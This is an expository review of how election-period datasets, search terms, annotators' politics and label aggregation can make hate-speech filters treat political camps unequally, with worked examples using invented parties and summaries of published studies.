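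The largest of these datasets was collected without using party vocabulary as search terms. For *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) collected 97,696 original posts on X that contained both "election" and "2024". Six large language models labelled the posts, and each classed between 4.3% and 8.6% of them as hate speech. The definition includes false statements that damage someone's reputation, so a lie about a candidate's finances could count. The team then combined the models' labels by majority vote. On 1,000 posts that paid workers had also labelled, such combinations identified on average 64% of the posts that most workers considered hate speech.

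Campaign vocabulary has also entered datasets meant for general use. In *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019) built OLID, the official dataset of an international contest in detecting offensive language. Half of its tweets came from six political searches: "MAGA" (short for Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again"), "antifa", "liberals", "conservatives", "gun control" and replies to Breitbart News, which they describe as far-right. They added political terms because these tend to bring in more offensive tweets. They stored no information about users, so researchers cannot tell from the dataset which political side a speaker was on.

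| Dataset | Period | How the makers found posts | Posts | Share labelled hateful | Politics recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEHate/CHUNAV (India) | Nov 2021–Mar 2022 | Neutral election hashtags | 11,457 | 8.5% | Type of target, no party |
| NEHATE (Nepal) | Apr–May 2022 | Party names, election words | 13,505 | 14.0% | Type of target, no party |
| EkoHate (Nigeria) | Ten weeks, 2023 election | Three candidates' accounts | 3,398 | Under 18%, plus 41% abusive | Candidate's account |
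| Grimminger and Klinger (US) | Autumn 2020 | Names, slogans, nicknames | 3,000 | 11.7%, including offensive | Stance towards candidates |
| USE24-XD, from *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* | Oct 2024–Jul 2025 | "election" and "2024" | 97,696 | 4.3–8.6% | None |
| OLID (general) | Published 2019 | Half from political searches | 14,100 | 32.9% offensive | Type of target, no party |

These shares depend on the definitions used and on how hard each team looked for abuse, so they can't be used to rank countries by how hateful their campaigns were.

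### Search terms that catch one camp's insults

Grimminger and Klinger's search list included "Sleepy Joe", "Slow Joe", "Phony Kamala" and "Monster Kamala", but no insulting nickname for Trump or his running mate, Mike Pence. A tweet that abused Biden only by nickname could therefore enter the collection, while a tweet that called Trump "DonTheCon" entered only if it also contained another search term. The collection would overrepresent the first kind of abuse and underrepresent the second. A filter trained on it might then favour Democrats by recognising attacks on Biden more reliably and by flagging more posts from Trump's supporters, who use those nicknames most, including harmless posts that contain the word "sleepy".

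In the finished corpus, 108 of the 404 tweets against Biden (26.7%) were hateful or offensive, compared with 18.5% of those against Trump. Grimminger and Klinger warn that their search terms may have influenced such results, and "sleepy" was among the ten words most typical of hateful tweets. A fairly small effect would explain the gap. If 41 of the 108 tweets had entered the corpus only because the search terms included nicknames, removing those tweets would leave 67 out of 363, or 18.5%, the same share as for Trump.

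The corpus contains more hateful tweets against Trump (156) than against Biden (108) because twice as many tweets opposed Trump, although a larger share of the tweets opposing Biden were hateful. More examples generally help a filter recognise more forms of abuse, which would help it catch abuse of Trump. A higher share of hateful tweets makes a filter more likely to treat the name itself as a sign of hate, which would affect tweets about Biden. The two effects could partly cancel out. Grimminger and Klinger did not compare their filter's errors by political side, so their results do not show which is stronger.

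Searching for a slogan does not always make the slogan look hateful. In OLID, annotators judged 38.0% of the tweets found with "liberals" to be offensive, 27.7% of those found with "MAGA" and 23.2% of those found with "conservatives", compared with 32.9% of the whole dataset. A filter given only the search term would therefore treat "liberals" as a sign of offence and "MAGA" as a slight sign of harmlessness. If most people who write about "liberals" are their opponents, the resulting false positives would fall on conservatives, but OLID does not record who wrote the tweets.

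Lists of slurs leave a different gap because they miss hateful posts that contain no slurs. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, give two examples. One tweet mocks Republicans for achieving nothing while they control every branch of government, and the other recommends ridiculing "Libs" in front of the whole country. To find such posts, the team drew a random sample of tweets, scored them with models trained on five existing datasets, and sent a selection of the high-scoring tweets to annotators. One of the five datasets was Grimminger and Klinger's corpus, so this method can pass on the effects of the search terms used to build it.

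### How a slogan becomes a sign of hate

Suppose 6,000 posts on a platform contain the slogan "Harbour First", and 60 of them, or 1%, are hateful. A researcher collects posts by searching for common insults, and her search finds all 60 hateful posts but only 40 of the 5,940 harmless ones. Her finished training set has 200 hateful posts and 800 harmless ones. The last column of the table below divides a term's share of the hateful posts by its share of the harmless ones.

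| Word or slogan | Hateful posts containing it | Harmless posts containing it | Ratio of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rats" | 40 of 200 (20%) | 10 of 800 (1.25%) | 16 |
| "Harbour First" | 60 of 200 (30%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 6 |
| "Steady Meadow" | 10 of 200 (5%) | 90 of 800 (11.25%) | 0.44 |
| "vote" | 80 of 200 (40%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 1 |

A simple filter called naive Bayes starts with the overall odds that a post is hateful, here 200 ÷ 800 = 0.25, and multiplies them by the ratio for each word it recognises. It then divides the final odds by one plus those odds to get a probability, which is the post's score. For "Harbour First! Vote on Thursday", the odds are 0.25 × 6 × 1 = 1.5, which gives a score of 0.60. "Steady Meadow! Vote on Thursday" scores 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags Harbour's harmless post but not Meadow's, although the posts differ only in their slogans.

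Raising the threshold to 0.7 would stop the filter from flagging the harmless Harbour post, but it would replace the gap in false positives with a gap in recall. A post that calls migrants rats scores 0.96 with Harbour's slogan and 0.64 with Meadow's, so the filter would catch only the Harbour version. Neural networks process words in context and may depend less on a single slogan, but they learn from the same unbalanced examples.

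In real election datasets, some party and politician names are more prominent in hateful tweets than in others, so a filter could learn to use those names as a shortcut for detecting hate. Thapa and colleagues measured each word's prominence in hateful and non-hateful tweets, using a score that rises when a word is frequent in a tweet and falls when it is common across the whole collection. The name of the UML party scored 0.20 among hateful tweets and 0.14 among the rest. The surname of Sher Bahadur Deuba, one of the most-mentioned politicians, ranked in the top five for hateful tweets but not for non-hateful ones. In the Indian data, Jafri and colleagues found the same pattern for both main parties. The BJP scored 0.083 among hateful tweets against 0.058 among the others, and the Congress party scored 0.099 against 0.083.

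These figures describe the training text and don't show whether a filter relies on the names. Such reliance could explain one of the errors that Thapa and colleagues report. A Nepali user joked that tweeting about the election was pointless because Prachanda, the Maoist leader, was not going to sit the user's exams for them. Annotators labelled the joke harmless, but a filter classed it as hateful. The researchers attribute such errors to sarcasm, but a filter that had learned to associate Prachanda's name with hate would make the same mistake. Testing the filter on the same joke with a different name would help distinguish the two explanations.

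Enriquez and Estuar (2023), in *Determining Linguistic Features of Hate Speech from 2016 Philippine Election-Related Tweets*, found that hateful and non-hateful tweets differed in which language dominated and how often the writer switched languages. They suggest using these differences to improve filters. But if one candidate's supporters switch languages more than another's, a filter that treats switching as a sign of hate would flag more of their harmless posts.

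People can see some of these patterns unaided. One team in the OLID contest noticed that "#maga", "#kavanaugh", "antifa" and "liberals" occurred often in the training data (*Identifying Offensive Posts and Targeted Offense from Twitter*, 2019). The team used such patterns to write rules that decided whether an offensive tweet was aimed at anyone. It did not consider the rules robust, and suspected that the patterns came partly from the way the data had been collected.

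### Incumbents, challengers and prolific authors

Politicians in office attract more attention, so datasets contain more text about them. EkoHate has 1,682 tweets from the account of Lagos's incumbent governor, Babajide Sanwo-Olu, 1,385 from that of Gbadebo Rhodes-Vivour and 332 from that of Abdul-Azeez Adediran. About 41% of each candidate's tweets are abusive, or roughly 690 for Sanwo-Olu and 136 for Adediran. Ilevbare and colleagues used 70% of the data for training, so their filter would have learned from about 480 abusive tweets for Sanwo-Olu and 95 for Adediran. It would probably miss more of the abuse specific to Adediran. This would be hard to confirm in an audit, because the 20% of tweets kept for testing would include only about 27 abusive ones from his account.

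The candidate with the most posts in a dataset may not have the largest share of hateful ones. The share of hateful tweets in Rhodes-Vivour's collection was more than four percentage points higher than in either rival's, although the incumbent's collection was larger. A filter can therefore be trained on fewer posts about the candidate who receives the highest proportion of abuse.

Attacks also concentrate on governments between elections. Agarwal, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech in Political Discourse*, studied 2.5 million tweets to and from 553 British members of parliament in October and November 2017, a few months after a general election. Members of the governing Conservative Party received more hate than others, especially if they held government posts. Abuse also grew when a politician was already receiving many messages, as during a scandal. A filter trained on tweets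 from those months would learn from many attacks on Conservatives, and might be worse at detecting attacks on Labour ministers after a change of government. However, the study identified hate by a majority vote of 18 existing classifiers, so any political skew in those classifiers would affect its comparison of the parties.

A few people can also write most of a dataset's hateful posts. Rahman and colleagues note that in a widely used collection of racist and sexist tweets, published by Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy in 2016, one user wrote 96% of the racist tweets and another wrote 44% of the sexist ones. A filter trained on this collection can score well by recognising one person's favourite phrases. If that person ended every post with "Harbour First", the slogan would look hateful because of a single author. An ordinary test would not reveal the problem, because randomly dividing the posts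 puts the same author's tweets in both the training set and the test set.

Wiegand and colleagues examined this author bias in 2019, together with topic bias, which arises when the hateful posts in a dataset cluster around a few subjects. They found that filters scored much lower on popular datasets under realistic conditions that reduced these biases. The problem was clearest in datasets whose makers had searched for particular content instead of sampling at random. Almost all election datasets are built from such searches, and their topic is the contest between the parties.

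Organised campaigns can have the same effect as a prolific author. In *Dissecting Hate Speech Campaigns in the 2016 Philippine Elections on Facebook*, Hosamane and Garimella estimated that over 12% of comments on political pages were hate speech and that supporters of Rodrigo Duterte, who won the presidency, started more than 90% of it. These supporters often posted the same message many times. The 90% figure is partly due to the sample, in which 53.4% of the 1,285 pages and groups supported Duterte and 9.9% opposed him. The researchers used hashtags to identify users' politics, which worked for only 0.4% of users, although these users wrote 10.3% of the comments.

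Dataset makers have to decide whether to keep repeated copies of a message. If they do, a filter may train on one side's message thousands of times and associate everything in it with hate, including the candidate's name. Deleting the copies, as Thapa and colleagues did with repeated tweets, probably makes such associations less likely. But because each message then counts only once, the dataset understates how much abuse the campaign produced and is a poor guide to how much hate each side posts.

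### Where the harmless examples come from

A filter also learns from the posts labelled harmless, and these may come disproportionately from one camp. Before choosing the final search terms for OLID, the team tested nine terms on a total of 300 tweets. Two of the searches collected replies to the left-leaning *New Yorker* and the right-leaning Breitbart. Only 8.3% of the replies to the *New Yorker* were offensive, and the team wanted about 30% of the dataset to be offensive, so it dropped that search and kept Breitbart. The team based this decision on few tweets, because the 300 were split among nine searches.

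About two-thirds of the Breitbart replies in the final dataset were harmless, so OLID has several hundred harmless replies to a right-wing outlet and none collected from its left-wing counterpart, the *New Yorker*. If the *New Yorker*'s readers discuss politics in their own way, a filter trained on OLID has had fewer harmless examples of that language to learn from. Some of the replies to each outlet presumably came from its critics, which would weaken the effect.

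In other datasets, the harmless examples may come mostly from officials. *NLPineers@ NLU of Devanagari Script Languages 2025* (2024), an entry in a contest on hate speech in Hindi and Nepali, prints a few sentences from the contest's data. The two harmless Hindi examples are a denial of a newspaper report about election unrest and an announcement about arrangements for counting votes in Uttar Pradesh. The Hindi example labelled as hate only reports a claim by Rahul Gandhi, a leader of the Congress party, that any new government would be a Congress one. Three sentences are too few to show how common such labels are, but a filter trained on many like them could separate the two classes by distinguishing official notices from party politics, without learning anything about hatred.

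Election-period datasets may contain more harmless examples of the governing party's vocabulary than of the opposition's, even if both sides' supporters are equally abusive. Ministries publish dates, figures and announcements that include the names of the governing party's leaders, while the opposition's names appear mainly in arguments. A filter trained on this text could become more lenient towards posts that use the governing party's vocabulary. None of the studies of these datasets has measured this effect.

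### After the campaign

Slogans and names change their meaning once an election is over. If Harbour wins and names a new tax credit "Harbour First", thousands of people will mention it when they ask how to apply, but the filter in the worked example will still multiply their posts' odds by six. If opponents invent an insulting nickname for the new prime minister, it will add nothing to a post's score because it does not appear in the training data. As the filter ages, it keeps making false positives on old vocabulary and misses more of the new abuse. Which side gains depends on whose slogans remain in use and who invents the new insults.

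Some of the abuse in Grimminger and Klinger's corpus used expressions tied to a particular time, so they recommended that researchers develop models that can adapt to such expressions. Platform policies change too, and Wang and colleagues point out that Meta and X have altered theirs on transphobic speech. A filter trained on labels that followed an older policy can therefore learn a rule that a platform has since dropped.

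Collecting new data does not always solve the problem, because filters trained on older data sometimes select the new posts. *Overview of the HASOC Subtrack at FIRE 2021* (2021) explains that the organisers of HASOC, a contest in detecting hateful and offensive posts, trained a simple classifier on the contest's data from 2019 and 2020. They then used it to pick out tweets that were probably offensive from a new collection, which included tweets about violence after an election in West Bengal. This method saves annotators time but favours abuse that resembles that of earlier years.

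Filters can perform badly on text unlike their training data. Grimminger and Klinger tested three filters on the harmless tweets in their 2020 election corpus. The filter trained on the same corpus wrongly flagged about 6% of them. One trained on a 2019 collection from Twitter and Facebook flagged 23%, and one trained on tweets that Davidson and colleagues had found with a list of hate terms flagged 93%. When tested on Davidson's data, the election filter caught only 16% of the hateful or offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 75% of the harmless ones.

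Ageing cannot explain all of that. Most of Davidson's tweets were hateful or offensive, so a filter trained on them learns to label most text that way, and the teams also used different definitions and annotators. The same caution applies to EkoHate, the Nigerian dataset. When Ilevbare and colleagues trained a filter on the American election corpus, its F1 score for hateful tweets fell from 61% on American tweets to 34% on Nigerian ones. For a filter trained on EkoHate, the score fell from 89% on Nigerian tweets to 38% on American ones. Both datasets come from campaigns, so a filter trained on one country's election text may not work on an election elsewhere.

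No published study appears to have trained one filter on campaign text and another on text from outside a campaign, then compared their errors by political side. Experiments with the German GermEval tweets have varied the political leaning of the training text, but not whether it came from a campaign period. The claim that campaign text in particular makes filters unfair to one side therefore rests on the mechanisms described above, which are each plausible but only partly tested.

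A direct test would need posts from the same platform, both during and outside an election season, labelled by the same people under one definition. The two training sets should be the same size and have the same share of hateful posts, because a difference in either could itself change the errors. USE24-XD covers part of the 2024 campaign and more than eight months after the vote, but a limit of 10,000 posts a month early in the collection means that the great majority date from after election day. Every post also contains the words "election" and "2024", so even those from the summer of 2025 are about the campaign.

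## How annotators' politics enter the labels

Dataset makers often don't ask about the politics of the people who label posts. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), six people living in Germany labelled TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. The researchers recorded the annotators' ages, ethnicity and first languages but did not screen them for political orientation, which they list as a limitation.

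When researchers ask annotators about their politics, they may find far more from one party than the other. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) held a trial run with 117 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of these, 66% were Democrats, 23% Republicans and 11% independents. If three annotators were drawn at random from such a pool for each post, 46% of the posts would have no Republican annotator. Larger pools can be more balanced. *ARTICLE* (2024) describes a dataset with 17,280 annotators, of whom 43% were Democrats, 28% Republicans and 29% independents. An imbalance affects the labels only if people of different parties judge the same posts differently.

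### How liberals and conservatives rate the same posts

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues recruited Americans of varied race and politics through a short preliminary survey on Mechanical Turk. In one study, 641 people (59% liberal, 29% conservative) each rated the same 15 posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swearing, with no overlap between the categories. Participants rated how offensive each post seemed to them, how offensive it could seem to anyone, and how racist it was. The team averaged the first two ratings into one offensiveness score.

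Conservatives rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.37) and less racist (−0.44). Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in ratings that politics accounted for, about 14% for offensiveness and 19% for racism. Conservatives rated the posts with swearing as slightly more offensive (0.17). Offensiveness ratings for the posts in African American English did not differ significantly by political leaning.

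A difference between conservatives' and liberals' ratings of African American English appeared only in a separate study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post. Conservatives rated posts in the dialect as more offensive (a regression coefficient of 0.143) and more racist (0.206). Unlike the posts in the smaller set, these could also contain swearing and slurs, so conservatives may have been reacting partly to the vulgarity and not only to the dialect. For posts containing a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, the coefficient for racism was much larger, at 0.465. The raters' own race made no significant difference to how they rated the dialect.

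These results suggest that a mostly conservative pool of annotators would label fewer anti-Black posts as hateful, so a filter trained on its labels might miss more attacks on Black people. It might also flag more harmless posts in African American English. Most Black American voters support Democrats, so those errors would mainly affect one party's supporters, even if no annotator knew who had written the posts.

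Other evidence suggests that politics matters less. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed four datasets of harmful language that include individual annotators' ratings. Their statistical model accounted for the fact that some posts get higher ratings from everyone and some people rate everything higher. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself. Ideology mattered in one of them, but only in combination with other factors. For example, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals.

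Maurer and colleagues used a method that pushes small and uncertain effects towards zero, so it could miss weak ones. Their findings are also compatible with those of Sap and colleagues. If conservatives give lower ratings to anti-Black posts and higher ratings to swearing, the differences can cancel out across a mixed dataset, and an auditor who compared only the parties' average ratings would miss both.

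### Democrats, Republicans and independents

For their main study, Weerasooriya and colleagues set quotas to correct the imbalance they had found. They collected 2,310 comments from the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, and aimed for 20 annotators per comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six independents. Annotators said how offensive they found each comment and how offensive they thought people of the other affiliations would find it.

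The team compared the majority view of each group using Cohen's kappa (κ), which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two groups agree on 70% of comments and chance alone would give 50%, κ is 0.4. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Comments | Republicans and Democrats | Democrats and independents | Independents and Republicans |
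|---|---|---|---|
| General politics | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Mentioning abortion | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Mentioning guns | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

On abortion, Democrats differed sharply from the other two groups. The gun results are harder to interpret because no two groups agreed more than chance would predict, even those that agreed fairly well on general politics. Party differences may explain only part of this. κ, the measure of agreement, can also fall close to zero when almost all comments receive the same label, and a panel of six or seven people is small enough for individual quirks to matter. Comparing two panels of Democrats on the same comments would show how much of the disagreement is unrelated to party.

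Annotators were not good at predicting what would offend other groups. When predicting what would offend Republicans, Democrats agreed with Republicans' own answers at κ = 0.37 and independents at κ = 0.35, but Democrats and independents agreed more with each other (κ = 0.49). The difference was larger on abortion, where Republicans and independents largely agreed about what would offend Democrats (κ = 0.57), but neither group's predictions matched Democrats' answers better than chance. A company with few annotators from one party therefore can't rely on the others to predict that party's reactions, and the others' agreement with each other could make wrong labels look reliable.

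Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025), in *Hope vs. Hate*, found a smaller party difference. They gave each of 3,750 YouTube comments on LGBTQ+ news to one Democrat, one Republican and one independent, recruited through the survey site Prolific. The annotators labelled each comment positive, negative or neutral towards LGBTQ+ people, or irrelevant to them. Agreement was 0.48 between Democrats and independents, 0.41 between Democrats and Republicans, and 0.40 between Republicans and independents. These labels record stance rather than hatefulness, so a polite argument against same-sex marriage would count as negative, though many hate-speech policies would allow it.

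Partisans may also agree about which groups to protect but disagree about how much to remove. In December 2023, Solomon, Hall and colleagues asked 3,357 Americans what they would do with hateful posts if they ran a social media platform (*Illusory interparty disagreement*, 2024). Democrats were generally about 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to remove the posts. But both parties prioritised removing posts attacking Black people and Jews over posts attacking white people, and neither was harsher on posts by the other party's supporters. The main exception was posts attacking Palestinians, which Democrats but not Republicans prioritised over posts attacking white people.

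Solomon and colleagues told participants whom each post targeted and whether its language was merely critical, uncivil, dehumanising or an incitement, so participants didn't have to recognise hatred for themselves. Sap and colleagues instead asked participants to decide whether a line such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference" was racist. People who agree that a platform should remove racist posts may still label that line differently.

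### How a majority vote creates a single "truth"

Most datasets reduce several annotators' judgements to one label by majority vote. Suppose five people label the post "Migrants are turning our towns into slums". The three who support the invented Meadow party consider the post hateful, and the two who support its rival, Harbour, consider it a harsh opinion. The label is "hateful" by three votes to two. If a Harbour supporter had replaced one Meadow supporter, the same post would have been labelled "not hateful" by the same margin. A dataset that stored only the final label would not show how close the vote had been.

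Now suppose that every Meadow supporter in the pool considers such posts hateful and no Harbour supporter does. If a share p of the pool supports Meadow and the dataset maker draws five annotators at random for each post, the chance of a "hateful" label is:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If two-thirds of the pool supports Meadow, 79% of these posts will be labelled hateful. With one annotator per post, the figure would be 67%, and with 15 it would be 91%. Adding annotators from the same uneven pool therefore makes the labels more consistent but reduces the minority's influence.

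Training can remove the rest of that influence. *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (2024) points out that random assignment leaves some labels reflecting Democratic views and others Republican ones, which makes the training data inconsistent. In the example, a post's text does not show which panel labelled it, so a filter whose scores match the labels on average will give all such posts a score of about 0.79. It will flag all of them at a threshold of 0.5, as Meadow supporters would want, and none at 0.95, as Harbour supporters would want, even though Harbour supporters are the minority in the pool.

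Supporters of a real party don't all agree, which weakens the effect of the pool's political make-up. Suppose 70% of Meadow annotators and 40% of Harbour annotators would call a typical post of this kind hateful. Panels of five would then label 68% of such posts hateful if two-thirds of the pool supported Meadow, and 50% if two-thirds supported Harbour. If each party's supporters were unanimous, the same change in the pool would reduce the figure from 79% to 21%. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, cites a finding that changing the make-up of a jury of annotators altered 14% of toxicity decisions, though this figure is not specific to political party.

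Outvoted annotators' labels can be reasonable. For *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024), an expert examined 200 posts on which annotators had disagreed, half of them from a dataset about sexism, and judged most of the minority labels to be justifiable. This was one person's judgement, but it suggests that a majority vote discards justifiable labels as well as mistakes. Some dataset makers discard the disputed posts themselves. When Pofcher and colleagues created majority labels, they left out the 11.3% of comments that had received three different labels, so the combined dataset lacked some of its most contested examples.

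### What a policy means and how it applies

Annotators can disagree about what a policy means or about how it applies to a particular post. Suppose a policy forbids comparisons that dehumanise migrants. Two annotators may disagree about whether "Migrants are flooding in" is such a comparison or an ordinary figure of speech. A clearer definition could settle this disagreement about the policy's meaning. They may also agree that calling migrants rats breaks the rule, but disagree about whether "Send these rats home" refers to migrants or to the politicians in an attached photograph. Seeing the whole conversation might help them decide, but a clearer definition would not.

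Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes of disagreement between annotators. Annotators may make mistakes, which calls for better training and checks. The policy may be ambiguous, which calls for clearer wording. Annotators may also have different values, and someone then has to decide how to take account of them. A majority vote treats all three causes the same way. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and values are hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often involves choosing between values. For example, a company that decides whether "flooding in" is dehumanising is also taking a position in an argument about immigration.

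Many disagreements between annotators are about whether a post is hateful or offensive, which is often unclear for insults to a party's voters. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset in which three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 43% of the disputed test posts, they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive.

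HateXplain's annotators also highlighted the words behind their decisions. In 73% of the pairs who disagreed about this line, at least 30% of the words that either person highlighted were highlighted by both. Muhumuza and colleagues infer that annotators mostly noticed the same language but set different thresholds for hate. However, pairs who chose the same label had about as much overlap, and short posts contain few words to highlight, so the overlap is only weak evidence that misreading didn't cause the disagreements.

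In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and asked each group to label the same 200 tweets. They measured agreement with Fleiss' κ, a version of kappa for more than two people. The group asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful had a κ of 0.20. The group given a short definition of hate speech did no better, at 0.15, but the group with detailed guidelines reached 0.78. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to have come from people using different criteria. The experiment did not compare annotators by political party, so it doesn't show how much detailed rules would narrow a partisan gap.

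Researchers can also ask annotators to record which written guideline they applied to each post, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. Two people who cite different guidelines probably disagree about what the policy covers. If they cite the same one but choose opposite labels, the dispute is more likely to be about the post.

### Strict rules or recorded disagreement

The main argument for strict written rules is that a platform has to apply one policy to everyone. Annotators then label posts according to the policy, whether or not they agree with it. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), for example, three native speakers labelled each tweet using categories based on the platform's own definitions. Röttger and colleagues add that written rules make a dataset's assumptions visible, so outsiders can challenge them, and that disagreement between annotators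 under such rules helps researchers find mistakes and unclear wording.

A drawback of written annotation rules is that whoever writes them chooses which view the filter will learn. If a policy protects one party's voters but not the other's, annotators from both parties could apply it perfectly and still produce a one-sided filter with excellent agreement scores. No policy covers every case, so annotators still use their own judgement on the rest. Röttger and colleagues cite earlier research in which special instructions reduced racial bias in labels but did not eliminate it.

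Researchers can also ask annotators for their personal judgements and keep every answer, instead of giving them a shared rule to apply. They can then see which posts annotators from different parties label differently, and recalculate the labels for a pool with a different political balance. But capturing a representative range of opinion may take dozens or even hundreds of annotators per post. Without a shared rule, researchers also struggle to tell a sincere minority view from a careless error, and the platform still has to decide whether to remove the post.

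Keeping annotators' disagreement in the training data doesn't guarantee a more accurate filter. Muhumuza and colleagues trained one model on majority labels, another on the proportion of votes for each label, and a third on each annotator's labels separately. On posts where annotators had agreed, all three were right about 80% of the time or slightly more. On disputed posts, their accuracy was 58%, 58% and 55%, respectively. But accuracy is a poor test if the majority label counts as correct, because it doesn't measure how well a model represents minority views. When the model trained on individual annotators' labels was wrong about posts on the line between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was only 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the model trained on majority labels. A platform could use that uncertainty to send disputed posts to human reviewers.

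Strict rules are the better basis for labels when a filter enforces one policy. Dataset makers can still keep each annotator's labels and record the annotator's politics, which would let an auditor check whether one party's supporters apply the rules differently.

### From annotators to a working filter

A gap between annotators does not show how large the gap is in a deployed filter. Participants in these studies mostly gave personal reactions, whereas a company's reviewers may follow long written rules. Those reviewers may also have a different political balance, and the threshold the company chooses determines which differences in score affect users.

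Pofcher and colleagues trained separate copies of the language model Llama 3 on labels from Democrats, Republicans and independents, then ran the three models on 150,000 new comments. Agreement was 0.67 between the Democratic and independent models, and 0.57 between the Republican model and each of the others. All three figures were higher than those for the human annotators, perhaps because a model trained on many people's labels averages out some individual quirks.

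The Republican model still differed more from the other two than they did from each other, so some of the partisan difference remained after training. Part of that difference seems to come from plain mistakes rather than values. For example, the Republican model classed a comment opposing a ban on transgender people in the military as negative towards LGBTQ+ people. The experiment is also an extreme case, because each model learned from only one group. Two filters trained on mixed pools of annotators would probably differ less.

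The choice of training dataset can also greatly affect what a filter flags. Weerasooriya and colleagues ran nine filters on three million YouTube comments. They had trained eight on different public datasets, and the ninth was Detoxify, an existing toxicity model. Nearly half of the comments were flagged by no filter, about 17.5% by exactly one, and only 0.03% by all nine. Agreement among the filters was between 0.22 and 0.27, depending on the news channel.

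The team also compared the filters' majority decision with the annotators' judgements of general political comments. Agreement was 0.23 with Republicans, 0.19 with Democrats and 0.17 with independents. Swearing may explain some of the small difference, since Republicans considered 94% of comments containing "fuck" offensive and Democrats 88%. The team deliberately included many comments that the filters disagreed on, so agreement might be higher on an ordinary feed.

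Only a small pilot by Sap and colleagues compared a widely used commercial filter, Google's Perspective API, with ratings from people whose attitudes were known. On anti-Black posts, the filter's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even a firm result would show only whose ranking of the posts the filter's scores resembled, not how many harmless posts by each party's supporters the filter wrongly flagged.

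## Experiments that change the politics of the training text

To test whether the politics of the training text skews a filter, researchers have to change the text and keep the rest of the training the same. They can rarely do this by sorting an existing dataset by author. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020) reviewed 63 datasets and found only four that fully described who had written the posts, and all four contained synthetic text.

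Two teams therefore added partisan text to the training data themselves. Wich, Bauer and Groh (2020), in *Impact of Politically Biased Data on Hate Speech Classification*, changed the harmless examples in a German training set. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, changed the unlabelled text used to pretrain a language model and kept the labelled examples the same.

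### Replacing the harmless tweets

Wich and colleagues started from GermEval, a collection of 15,567 German tweets labelled for two contests in 2018 and 2019. The labels mark tweets as offensive or not, so filters trained on them detect offensive language in general, not only hate speech. The researchers kept the 5,147 offensive tweets in every version of the training set and replaced a third, two-thirds or all of the 10,420 inoffensive ones with tweets from a left-wing network, a right-wing network or a neutral sample.

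To find partisan tweets, the team chose seven accounts on each side, including politicians, a party youth organisation, ideological news websites and a group that security agencies class as extremist. They looked for users who had retweeted at least four of the seven, dropped anyone who appeared on both sides, and added the accounts these users often retweeted. "Left" and "right" in this experiment therefore refer to committed networks, some of them radical, rather than ordinary voters. The neutral tweets came from Twitter's live stream.

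The team controlled for topic because, if the left-wing tweets had been mostly about rent and the right-wing ones mostly about migration, subject rather than politics could have caused a difference between the filters. They fitted a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to the original inoffensive tweets. They then selected new tweets so that each sample had the same mix of topics as the originals.

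For each network and replacement rate, the team drew ten samples and trained three filters on each, giving 30 F1 scores per condition. They tested every filter on the one-third of tweets left out of training. At full replacement, the average F1 score was 84.8% with neutral tweets, 83.1% with left-wing tweets and 78.7% with right-wing tweets. All three differed by more than chance would explain. The right-wing filters scored differently from the others once a third of the tweets had been replaced, while the left-wing and neutral filters differed from each other only at full replacement.

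All the scores rose as the team replaced more tweets. Wich and colleagues think this happened because the new tweets were less like the offensive ones than the tweets they replaced, so the filters could partly separate the two classes by where the tweets came from. The higher scores therefore may not mean that partisan text improves a filter.

### What the gap in F1 measures

Each filter's test contained the same kind of harmless tweets as its training set. The right-wing filters had to distinguish GermEval's offensive tweets from right-wing tweets, and the neutral filters from neutral ones. The right-wing filters may therefore have scored lower because right-wing tweets resembled the offensive tweets more closely. They would not necessarily do worse on a platform's ordinary mix of posts. Testing all the filters on one shared set of tweets would have separated these possibilities.

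The size of the networks may also have mattered. The team's figures imply about 440 qualifying retweeters on the left and 1,750 on the right. If the left-wing tweets came from fewer authors, the filters may have recognised them more easily because the same authors could appear in both training and test data.

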